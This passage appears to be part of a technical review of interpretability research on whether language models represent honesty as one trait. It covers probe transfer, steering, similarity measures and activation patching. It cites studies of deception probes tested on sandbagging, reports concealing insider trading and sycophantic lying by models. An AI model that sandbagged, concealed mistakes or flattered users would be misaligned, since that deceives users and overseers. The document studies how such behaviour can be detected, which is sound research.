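A direction that drives honesty in every context should change answers when researchers steer with it. Ying and colleagues tried this in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the change in

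log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

The domain-specific directions raised the difference in log-probability between the correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered this difference by 0.07. On the questions where the model was already most confident of the correct answer, the domain-specific directions raised it by about 0.10 and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. The general direction made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so.

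The general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, as in the two-number example, with no role of its own in the model. That would count against the one-trait claim. But the test contained only factual questions, which favours directions made from factual statements, and the general direction also contained a part for sycophancy. The direction made from sycophancy alone did even more harm. A fair test would steer with the general direction in every domain it is supposed to cover. The effects were also small, and steering mostly strengthened or weakened preferences the model already had.

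### Before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues also compared base Llama models, which have only been pretrained, with their post-trained chat versions. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter base models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, a similar gap appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

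So the overlap between two kinds of dishonesty can change. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves a model's representation of sycophancy away from its representation of other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other.

Narrower training may not change the overlap. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, trained two small models to contradict mistaken users. Sycophancy fell by 93% in one and 46% in the other, while the AUROC of probes trained on sycophancy and tested on false statements changed by no more than 0.026. A developer who retrains a model on English chats can't assume that the overlap will change or that it will stay the same, and would have to measure the matrix again.

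### Failed transfer with a shared direction

A probe can also fail in a new context because it has learned a shared feature along with another whose relation to disclosure changes between contexts. Suppose again that activations have two numbers. The first rises by 1 when the model discloses a mistake, in every context. The second tracks apologies, which are more common with disclosure in the English chats but less common with it in the reports. If disclosing replies in English average (1, 2) and concealing ones average (0, 0), the difference in means is (1, 2). A probe using that direction gives a disclosing report at (1, −1) a score of −1, below the 0 it gives a concealing report at (0, 0). If all the reports follow this pattern, the AUROC is 0, even though the first number alone would perfectly separate disclosing from concealing replies in both contexts.

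In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that failures can have this cause in practice. They trained a deception probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then broke the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most, and let the probe use only a few of them, with its weights still learned only from the role-play data. It scored 0.929 on the reports with about 15 components and 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14.

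Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that these scores are an upper limit on what the role-play data could achieve, because they chose the components by checking which ones helped on labelled examples from the target context. When a language model chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to track, without any target data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. The components on which the original probe relied most transferred no better than the probe itself. Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on the components, so their experiment shows that one small model contains readable information shared across the contexts, but gives no evidence that this information drives the deception.

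Pandey's results also complicate the low sycophancy scores. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts scored 0.83 to 0.85 on true and false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey attributes the earlier failures to probes that pick up details specific to each task. But the two studies also label different things. Pandey's probe uses the end of the prompt to detect whether the user's claim is wrong, regardless of the model's reply, while Ying and colleagues' probe uses the reply to detect whether the model has abandoned its own answer. A model could easily represent a user's error like any other falsehood but represent abandoning its own answer differently.

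### Perfect transfer with a shared template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports the highest scores in this literature. Nyoma collected honest and false answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 12 factual questions in each of three subjects (geography, science and history), then trained a probe on each subject and tested it on the other two. All six cross-subject AUROCs were 1.000.

Every lie followed a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short direct question. Nyoma points out that a probe that detected only the fiction game would get the same perfect scores across the whole matrix. Von Klinski and colleagues removed the same confound by placing true and false answers under one prompt. Here it affects every row and column, so adding more subjects would not expose it, because transfer can rule out only confounds that change between contexts.

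Nyoma's steering results fit this reading. Adding the direction to honest runs made all eight answers incoherent and story-like, with Everest becoming "Snowfall". The answers at first seemed to be lies because none contained the correct word, but none was a plausible falsehood. Subtracting the direction from lying runs never restored the truth. Nyoma concludes that the model's deception can be read but not steered. A direction for "we are playing a fiction game" would behave in much the same way, although a direction made from a different kind of prompt worked no better.

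The other prompt was a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other, within the same model family, had a mean AUROC of 0.873. This is lower than 1.000 but much more informative, because the wording of the fiction game can't explain it. Both games still require a falsehood, so the probes may be detecting that instruction.

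The direction found by Sadhu and colleagues averaged 0.728 on unseen datasets, well above the 0.557 for random directions, but a classifier that used only word frequencies also averaged 0.728. Detection accuracy did not change when they deleted the rule that a text was supposed to obey or swapped it for another. The direction therefore wasn't detecting whether a text broke that particular rule when it worked on new datasets.

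### Do persona-based coordinates help?

If probes fail because they learn too much about their training data, giving them less information could help. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) reduced each activation to three numbers chosen to reflect differences between personas. For deception, they had Llama 3.2-3B answer ten questions about disclosure as eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and as seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each persona and found the three directions along which these averages differed most. The probe's only inputs were each reply's positions along these directions. They did the same for sycophancy, with personas such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser.

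Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, the persona coordinates improved transfer for most pairs of datasets. The largest gains came where ordinary probes had transferred badly. Some scores fell, especially when a probe was tested on the dataset it was trained on. We would expect this pattern if each dataset's direction is the sum s + u of a shared part s and a local part u, and the persona coordinates keep s but discard much of u.

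The shared part may not be honesty. When Mahadik and Skapars combined the personas for deception and sycophancy, the resulting coordinates also improved many transfers between the two behaviours. The coordinates may capture something as broad as the difference between a scrupulous character and a shady one. That would help a company detect many kinds of misconduct, but it would make the coordinates poor evidence about any single value.

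The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters. Probes transferred well within each cluster and poorly between them, though the new coordinates narrowed the gap. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters are a property of the model or a result of how they built the coordinates. Deception showed no such clusters. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that in Gemma-2-9B-IT, the scores of probes for different types of deception could rise together, be unrelated or move in opposite directions.

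They tested only two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and adding more personas did not always help. Some test sets were also tiny. The smallest had 22 replies, half of them sycophantic, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 pairs to rank. Moving a single reply from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes 11 of those pairs, which shifts the AUROC by 0.09.

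## How is the similarity of two value representations measured?

A transfer matrix compares two directions indirectly, by testing how well each one sorts cases from the other context. Researchers can also compare the directions directly, or compare how a whole set of cases is arranged in activation space. The usual measures all equal 1 for a perfect match, but because they measure different things, the same two contexts can score near 1 on one and near 0 on another.

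### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It shows whether the directions point the same way and ignores how long they are. If disclosing a mistake moves the activations by (2, 0) in English chats and by (1, 0) in Swahili ones, the cosine is 1, although the English effect is twice as large.

The subtraction also cancels out any constant difference between the contexts, such as a vector that marks all Swahili text. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found a similar result in three models that generate both text and images. Text and image activations lay in clearly separate regions, but for many concepts, such as emotion, the steering vectors made from text and from images pointed in similar directions. The more similar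 the two vectors were, the better each one steered the other kind of output.

Plain cosine is a seriously flawed way to compare probes because it counts every dimension equally, while activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along most. In the truthfulness data of Ying and colleagues, activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. A probe's weights along the other directions barely change its scores, but they count fully in the cosine. Most pairs of truth probes therefore had a cosine near 0, even pairs that transferred almost perfectly.

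### Weighting directions by the data

Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting directions by how much the data vary along them:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations across all the test cases, a table of how much each number varies and how much each pair of numbers varies together.

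Suppose each activation consists of two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. Let w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1). The plain cosine is 0 because its numerator is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. In the Mahalanobis version, the numerator is 100 − 1 = 99 and the denominator is √101 × √101 = 101, so the similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98.

The formula is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same cases, so it depends on which cases are used. If the variances were 1 and 100 instead, the same two probes would have a similarity of −0.98. Anyone comparing an English probe with a Swahili one has to state whether Σ comes from the English chats or the Swahili ones.

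In the study by Ying and colleagues, Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicted how well a probe from one domain would score in another with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for plain cosine similarity. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a straight line accounts for. A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), covered eight combinations of model, layer and subject, including gender classification and ordinary language benchmarks. R² ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for Mahalanobis cosine similarity and from 0.057 to 0.723 for plain cosine similarity.

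The follow-up also explains why the relation is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between the two groups' average scores in the new context, divided by the typical spread within a group. If the groups are equally large, the scores in each follow a bell curve, and the best possible probe separates the groups very well, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For s = 0, 1 and 2, the AUROC is 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92, and the similarity is 0, 0.45 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, at nearly the same rate, so a plot of one against the other is almost straight. The relation weakens when researchers use the difference in means instead of logistic regression, and R² falls to 0.79.

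This makes the result weaker evidence about a model's features. The comparison probe is built from labelled cases in the new context and sorts them almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate with it will sort them well too. Computing the similarity requires the same labelled cases as a transfer test, and a confound that distorts the transfer test will also distort the similarity. In the worked example, suppose the first number tracks formality and the second tracks disclosure. The two probes have the same sign for formality and opposite signs for disclosure, yet their similarity is 0.98. The result does show that a low plain cosine between two probes is poor evidence that the model stores a value differently in the two contexts.

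### Chance and the reliability ceiling

A cosine of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical cosine between unrelated directions and between two extractions of the same direction.

The cosine between two random directions in a space of d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above chance. But exceeding chance is too weak a test, because two directions can be similar for reasons unrelated to the value.

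Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes in a small model, OLMo-2 1B, for six kinds of moral content, such as care, loyalty and authority. The average cosine between these probes was 0.26. Six probes for non-moral properties such as tense, sentiment and topic, made in the same way, averaged only 0.013, so the moral probes share something. In both sets, each example had its own matched neutral sentence. When Reblitz-Richardson instead compared six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53. Subtracting the same neutral average from every concept adds a common component to the directions, which can raise their cosine. For example, if English and agent disclosures average (1, 0) and (0, 1), their cosine is 0. Subtracting a shared neutral average of (−1, −1) gives the directions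 (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8.

The 0.26 may still reflect something broader than morality. Moral sentences are also emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test a matched set of emotional but non-moral sentences.

The upper reference point is the reliability ceiling, which is how similar a direction is to itself when extracted from different data. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) measured it by splitting the patients into halves and extracting the direction from each half. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) did the same for emotions in a speech model, with different speakers in each half. The direction for anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. Surprise is therefore nearly as close to anger as anger is to itself, although 0.60 would look like only a moderate resemblance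 without the ceiling.

### Correcting for unreliable extraction

Noise in the extraction makes two directions look less alike than they are. Write each extracted direction as the true direction plus an error, d + e. If the errors in the two contexts are independent and average zero, they add nothing to the dot product on average, but they do make both vectors longer, which lowers the cosine. The correction undoes this:

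corrected similarity = observed similarity / √(r_A × r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the reliabilities, meaning the ceilings measured within each context. Suppose the English and Swahili disclosure directions have a cosine of 0.4, and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. Then √(0.8 × 0.5) is about 0.63, and the corrected similarity is 0.4/0.63, or about 0.63.

Charles Spearman introduced the formula in 1904 for use with correlations. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) lists its assumptions when used this way: the noise averages to zero for every item measured, the errors in the two measurements are independent, and no repetition shifts all the items together. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a version for the scores on which two systems base their decisions. This version also requires the noise to be unrelated to the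 signal.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail when researchers compare contexts. If the Swahili chats are translations of the English ones, any oddity in the originals affects both directions. In the speech study, about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from having the same speakers in both sets. Dividing by the reliabilities would only magnify such an error.

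The reliabilities must also come from the same amount of data as the observed similarity. A direction made from half the chats is noisier than one made from all of them, so a split-half reliability should be used to correct similarities between half-sample directions. The correction fails when a reliability is close to zero. Li and Ni applied it to two scores for how hard images are to classify, separately in each of 100 classes. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was beyond ±1, which is impossible, and the largest was about 24,000. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by their upper confidence limits, which gives a more cautious estimate.

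*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) applied the correction to probe directions from different models, after rotating one model's activations to line up with another's. On four tasks, the difference in means had a reliability of 0.78 to 0.97. Directions that partly corrected for the spread within each group, as trained classifiers do, had reliabilities below 0.2, so two such probes from the same context could look unrelated. For the difference in means, the similarity between models was still only 0.21 to 0.63 after correcting for noise and for what the rotation had lost, so noise was not the only reason the directions differed.

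Despite this, the probes transferred well. On one set of maths problems, the transferred direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the target model's own direction, but kept about 95% of that direction's advantage over guessing.

### When a value takes up several directions

A single cosine can't show whether two directions consist of a shared core plus parts specific to each context. Suppose activations have three numbers, and the disclosure direction is (1, 1, 0) in English chats and (1, 0, 1) in agent reports. Both directions contain the shared part (1, 0, 0), and their cosine is 0.5. Two directions that have no separate parts and point 60° apart would also have a cosine of 0.5.

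If researchers can extract several directions per context, they can compare the subspaces those directions span. They find the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. The angles within these pairs are called the principal angles. If Q_A and Q_B each have perpendicular unit columns that span one of the subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B. In the example, if the English subspace consists of the first two dimensions and the agent subspace of the first and third, the cosines are 1 and 0, so the subspaces share one direction and their remaining directions are perpendicular.

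The measured similarity of two subspaces depends on how many directions researchers include. On average, a random direction has k/d of its squared length inside a k-dimensional subspace of d dimensions, so large subspaces overlap by chance. Chance is also too weak a baseline. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a direction for moral dilemmas, such as a nurse breaking protocol to ease a dying patient's pain, lay in the plane spanned by the two moral concerns in conflict. The average share across layers was 9.1%, compared with 0.1% expected for a random direction and 3.9% for planes spanned by two unrelated moral concerns.

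### Comparing how cases are arranged

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts from cases instead of directions. Researchers take the same cases in both contexts, such as 50 English chats and their Swahili translations. Within each context, they calculate the distance D_ij between the activations of every two cases i and j. They then correlate the two tables of distances:

RSA = corr(D_ij in context A, D_ij in context B), over all pairs i < j

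The result shows whether cases that are close together in one context are also close together in the other, but not whether the model uses the same feature in both. Suppose three replies have the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0) in English chats, and (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3) in agent reports. The distances are 1, 3 and 2 in both contexts, so the tables match perfectly. But the replies vary along perpendicular directions, so a probe trained in one context couldn't tell them apart in the other.

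RSA ignores rotation, which helps when researchers compare different networks. Li and Ni trained an image classifier repeatedly from different random starting points. The same position in the list of activations had a reliability of 0.003 across training runs, and 0.813 after they rotated the runs into alignment. But two contexts within one language model already share their coordinates, and RSA discards the information about direction that the one-trait claim is about.

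Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares arrangements. In its linear form it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the activations in the two contexts, with a row for each case and a column for each activation dimension. Each column has an average of 0. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables, one for each context, that list the dot product of every pair of cases. As with RSA, rotating the activations in either context doesn't change it.

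CKA also gives most weight to whatever varies most, which is rarely the value. For example, suppose two numbers represent each of four chats. The first records the topic, (10, 10, −10, −10) across the chats, and the second records disclosure, (1, −1, 1, −1). If the topic numbers stay the same in the other context but the second numbers become (1, −1, −1, 1), which is uncorrelated with disclosure, CKA is 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999, although no linear probe could read disclosure in that context. If the disclosure numbers stay the same instead and the topic numbers become (10, −10, −10, 10), CKA falls to 0.0001, although a probe that reads the second number transfers perfectly.

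Alpman and Altun found a similar problem in real models, though they studied maps between models rather than CKA. Flexible maps, fitted on 20,000 neutral sentences, reproduced another model's activations better than a simple rotation, explaining 58% to 66% of the variance compared with 41%. But probes transferred better through the rotation. About 97% of the variance in the neutral sentences lay in the top quarter of directions, while a fifth of the truthfulness probe and two fifths of the maths probe lay outside those directions. The flexible maps had shrunk the remaining low-variance directions to improve the overall fit.

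One defense of CKA is that it measures the arrangement as a whole and shouldn't be used to test for one feature. Researchers can also narrow the comparison by first removing other properties from the representations. In the example, removing the topic changes the first score from 0.9999 to 0 and the second from 0.0001 to 1. But this only works for properties that researchers know about and can remove.

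Noise lowers the alignment between whole representations, just as it lowers a cosine. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) derives a reliability correction for this. It also shows that the standard formula for how much repeated observations improve reliability can underestimate the gain when the noise lies mostly in directions where the real content varies little. Differences in wording between captions of the same picture might be noise of this kind.

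### Do the relations among values match a theory?

Researchers can also compare tables to test a model against a theory of human values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges values in a circle. Neighbours, such as benevolence and universalism, support each other, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict.

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used a version of the value circle with 20 values, spaced 18° apart. The theory's expected similarity for two values is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. For each value, they took 200 questions, each with one answer that expresses the value and one neutral answer, and made steering vectors by seven methods. They subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each vector and computed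 the cosines of all 190 pairs. They then used rank correlation to compare the order of these cosines with the order the theory predicts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Four of the methods start from the activations of the two kinds of answer; contrastive activation addition, for example, takes the difference between their means. The other three methods start from the output and either adjust a vector until the model prefers the answer that expresses the value or estimate such an adjustment. For the base versions of two models, the table gives the increase in how often the model chose that answer, in percentage points, and the correlation with Schwartz's circle.

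| Method | Starts from | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Llama 3.1-8B | Correlation, Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | Activations | 11.7 | 0.46 | 17.6 | 0.50 |
| Sparse activation steering | Activations | 10.0 | 0.51 | 19.9 | 0.42 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 9.4 | 0.40 | 17.6 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 9.7 | 0.27 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
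| Optimisation steering | Output | 9.6 | 0.11 | 6.0 | −0.05 |
| BiPO | Output | 8.9 | 0.12 | 6.3 | 0.11 |
| COLD-Steer | Output | 5.5 | 0.03 | 7.5 | −0.04 |

On Qwen, optimisation steering worked about as well as sparse activation steering but lost nearly all of the structure. On Llama, most of the methods that kept the structure also steered far better, which makes it harder to separate structure from steering strength. The exception is ODESteer and COLD-Steer, which had similar gains but correlations of 0.31 and −0.04.

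Abootorabi and colleagues attribute the split to what each method rewards. A method that optimises the output can return any vector that changes the answer, whether or not the model represents the value that way. So someone who optimised one disclosure vector for English and another for Swahili could find little similarity between them even if the model used a single feature for both languages.

The structure also appeared in behaviour. With the methods that start from activations, steering a model towards one value tended to make it choose neighbouring values more often and opposing values less often. The other three methods showed almost no such pattern.

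The similarities match the theory only partly, since a rank correlation of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the variation in rank unexplained. The reported p-values, as low as about 10⁻¹³, treat the 190 pairs as independent observations, although they come from only 20 vectors. Because the average vector is subtracted, a negative cosine means that two values are less alike than usual, not necessarily that they are opposed. Some of the structure may also come from the data, since many of the source arguments are labelled with several values. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation for sparse activation steering on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31. It also fell for the model's unsteered activations, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of examples may explain part of the drop.

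Training a model to follow instructions weakened the match. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the correlation was 0.33 for sparse activation steering and 0.24 for the difference in means. Instruction-tuned models are the ones people chat with, and the claim that a value is one trait is usually about them.

Evidence from a second theory, Moral Foundations Theory, is mixed. The theory separates concerns that protect individuals, such as care, from those that bind groups, such as loyalty. For methods that start from activations, Abootorabi and colleagues found that cosines were 0.04 to 0.10 higher between concerns in the same family than between concerns in different families. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this division in OLMo-2, where care paired most consistently with sanctity, a group-binding concern. But six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways,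 so that test could not have reached the usual significance threshold even if the theory fitted perfectly.

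## What can swapping activations between contexts prove?

Two directions can be almost identical without either influencing what the model does. Steering can reveal an influence, but researchers choose how strongly to steer, and they may push the model into a state it would never reach by itself. With activation patching, they replace activations in one run with those the model computed in another. For example, they might take activations from a Swahili chat where the model discloses a mistake and patch them into an English chat. If this makes the model disclose a mistake there too, then something it computed in the first context has the same effect in the second.

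### How a swap works

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the basic procedure. Researchers pick two similar prompts that lead to different outputs, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the first prompt, the source, and save its activations. They then run the second, the base, but replace its activations at a chosen layer and token with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the saved activations carried information about the landmark. The swap can't locate the parts of the model that handle English or places in general, because both prompts are in English and about places.

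For disclosure, the base could be English chats in which the model has got a total wrong and usually conceals it, and the source could be Swahili chats in which it usually discloses such an error. The words differ, but both chats contain a marker where the assistant's reply begins, so researchers can swap the activations there. Suppose the model discloses its error in 20% of the English runs without the swap, in 90% of the Swahili runs, and in 70% of the English runs after the swap. The share of the effect recovered is

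(0.7 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.71

The share depends on the scale. Many patching studies use log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and on that scale the share for the same three rates is 0.62.

High recovery from a swap at a late layer is very weak evidence of a shared value. The last layer's output at the last token fully determines the next word, so a swap there always recovers the whole effect on that word, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?*. If the model was about to begin its Swahili reply with *samahani* ("sorry"), a late swap would put *samahani* into the English chat. The model might then disclose its error simply because it had started to apologise.

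Swapping only part of the state can keep the reply in English. If v is a direction of length 1, the swap along v is

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·v)v

Suppose the first of two numbers tracks disclosure and the second tracks language. The English concealing state is (1, 4) and the Swahili disclosing state is (3, −4). Replacing the English state's component along (1, 0) with the Swahili state's gives (3, 4), which combines the Swahili chat's disclosure with the English chat's language.

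### Predicting the exact output

An interchange intervention is a swap for which a hypothesis predicts the exact output. For example, the hypothesis might be that the model represents whether to disclose separately from which language to use. Swapping only the disclosure representation from the Swahili context into the English one should then produce an English sentence about the English user's expenses. If the reply gives the Swahili user's figures, the swap has transferred more than the decision to disclose. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

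Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), the sum is 0.60. For (1, 1), h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is 1.28, so the sum is 1.88. If h₁ stored the first input, moving it from the second run into the first should give "true". But the sum is then only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the prediction fails.

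The network stores the two inputs separately but spreads each over both numbers. Rotating the activations by 20 degrees produces two new numbers, each equal to one input. Swapping the first new number and then rotating back gives 1.88 and the predicted "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It starts from an arbitrary rotation and adjusts it in small steps so that the model's outputs after swaps match the hypothesis more closely. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends DAS to also learn how many dimensions to swap.

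A state can have perfect interchange accuracy without representing what it seems to. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another. DAS found a state with 100% interchange accuracy that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", but the state turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words. Similarly, a state that seems to represent the decision to disclose could consist of separate representations of "the earlier figure was wrong" and "this user is careful with money", with the decision made later.

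To test the one-trait claim, researchers should learn the subspace from swaps between English chats and use it unchanged for swaps from Swahili. A subspace trained on swaps from every context may combine separate features, as a probe trained on every context can.

### Controls for a swap

Recovery of 0.71 means little without comparisons. Here are some invented results for the same English chats.

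| State inserted into the English run | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| From a Swahili chat in which the model discloses an error | 0.70 |
| From a Swahili chat with no error to disclose | 0.35 |
| Disclosing state, swapped in a random subspace | 0.22 |

The third row controls for unrelated content. Swapping in activations from a Swahili chat without an error still raises disclosure by 15 points, perhaps because the swap disrupts whatever kept the model from disclosing. That leaves 35 of the 50 points specific to disclosure, so the recovered share falls from 0.71 to 0.50.

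The random subspace should have as many dimensions as the tested one, and swapping it should change the activations by the same amount. Two runs usually differ very little along any one random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, so an unscaled random swap would do almost nothing, and the tested subspace's effect would look large by comparison.

Researchers should also run the reverse swap, which inserts a concealing state into a run that would have disclosed. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the original swap tests whether a state is sufficient for the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary. If either of two mechanisms can trigger disclosure on its own, disabling one changes nothing because the other still works. Some parts of a model also become active only when another part fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated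 for about 70% of the lost effect. If the Swahili disclosing state triggers disclosure in English but the concealing state barely reduces it, English chats may have a second route to disclosure. Researchers should repeat both swaps with English as the source and Swahili as the base.

Finally, researchers need to check for side effects. If the model also apologises for totals that were correct, the swap has transferred a tendency to apologise. If its arithmetic gets worse, it may disclose more errors only because it makes more.

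### Word concepts swapped between languages

The best-developed swaps between contexts involve the meanings of single words. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 2 7B with five example translations followed by a word to translate. In one experiment, the task in the source prompt was to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the task in the base prompt was to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They swapped the activations at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time.

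Swapping at layers 0 to 11 made no difference, and the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". Swapping at layers 12 to 16 made it give the Italian word for "lemon", and swapping at later layers made it give the Italian word for "book". The output language therefore reached this token at an earlier layer than the concept did, and the model could combine one prompt's language with the other's concept.

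The results so far did not show whether the model represented "book" in the same way in every language, or had separate versions and translated between them. Dumas and colleagues swapped activations at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onwards, and the model output the Chinese word for "book". They then averaged the activations for "book" over five pairs of languages and inserted the average. Averaging preserves the concept if each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, but should produce an incoherent mix if the versions are separate. The average made the correct Chinese word more likely than activations from a single source did, and the same improvement appeared in five other models. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not produce this improvement, so it did not come just from using more data.

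One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the expected answer. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) excluded English and both of the base prompt's languages from its averages. The experiment tested 256 pairs of nouns on 26 checkpoints from EuroLLM-1.7B's pretraining. From early in training, inserting the average gave the right word about as often as ordinary translation, or more often, for most language pairs. The benefit was greatest when the output was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, so some languages connect to the shared representation better than others. Swahili was not in the model's training data, and results for Swahili-to-English translation fluctuated much more during training than those for other pairs.

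Körner and colleagues also read the outputs, and found that some apparent improvements occurred only because the model chose a different meaning of a word. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without the swap the model sometimes wrote "avocado", and with it "attorney", which counted as correct in the dataset. Averaging over many languages had removed a double meaning that exists only in some of them. A swap that raises disclosure could also work by changing which of several acceptable replies the model chooses, so counting disclosures isn't enough.

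### From a word to a value

These studies show that states from one language can work in another, but they tested nouns, and swaps are harder to interpret for values. The word to be translated is in the prompt, its representation is easy to find at its last token, and only a few answers are correct. A value has no specific location in the text and affects many decisions over a whole reply, and a model can disclose the same error in many different ways.

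A swap can also transfer a fact about the conversation instead of a value. If only the source chat contains an error, the swap may transfer just the information that an earlier figure was wrong, rather than the honesty that makes the model disclose it. Both chats should therefore contain a comparable error that the model has recognised, and differ only in whether the model discloses the error.

But researchers also need a way to make the model conceal the error in one chat. If they instruct it to keep quiet, the swapped activations may represent obedience to that instruction instead of dishonesty. They could instead use chats in which the model sometimes discloses an error and sometimes conceals it, without being told to do either. Those chats would differ in other ways, such as the size of the error or how annoyed the user seems, so researchers would have to match them on these features.

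### Unnatural states and dormant pathways

Swapping part of a state can produce a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that such interventions can activate hidden pathways. In the two-number example, the swap produced (3, 4). If the model's own English disclosures have activations near (3, 4), the swapped state is an ordinary one. If they are near (1, 7), English chats normally use the second number for disclosure, and the swap has made the model disclose through a different pathway. Researchers can check for this by comparing swapped states with natural ones, provided they have English chats in which the model discloses errors without intervention.

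Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a learned direction can use a pathway that is normally dormant. Their example is a network with three hidden units that simply copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x) and output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0 in ordinary runs. Swapping along the combined direction of the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives h = (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third unit had been swapped. But the second unit is now 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run.

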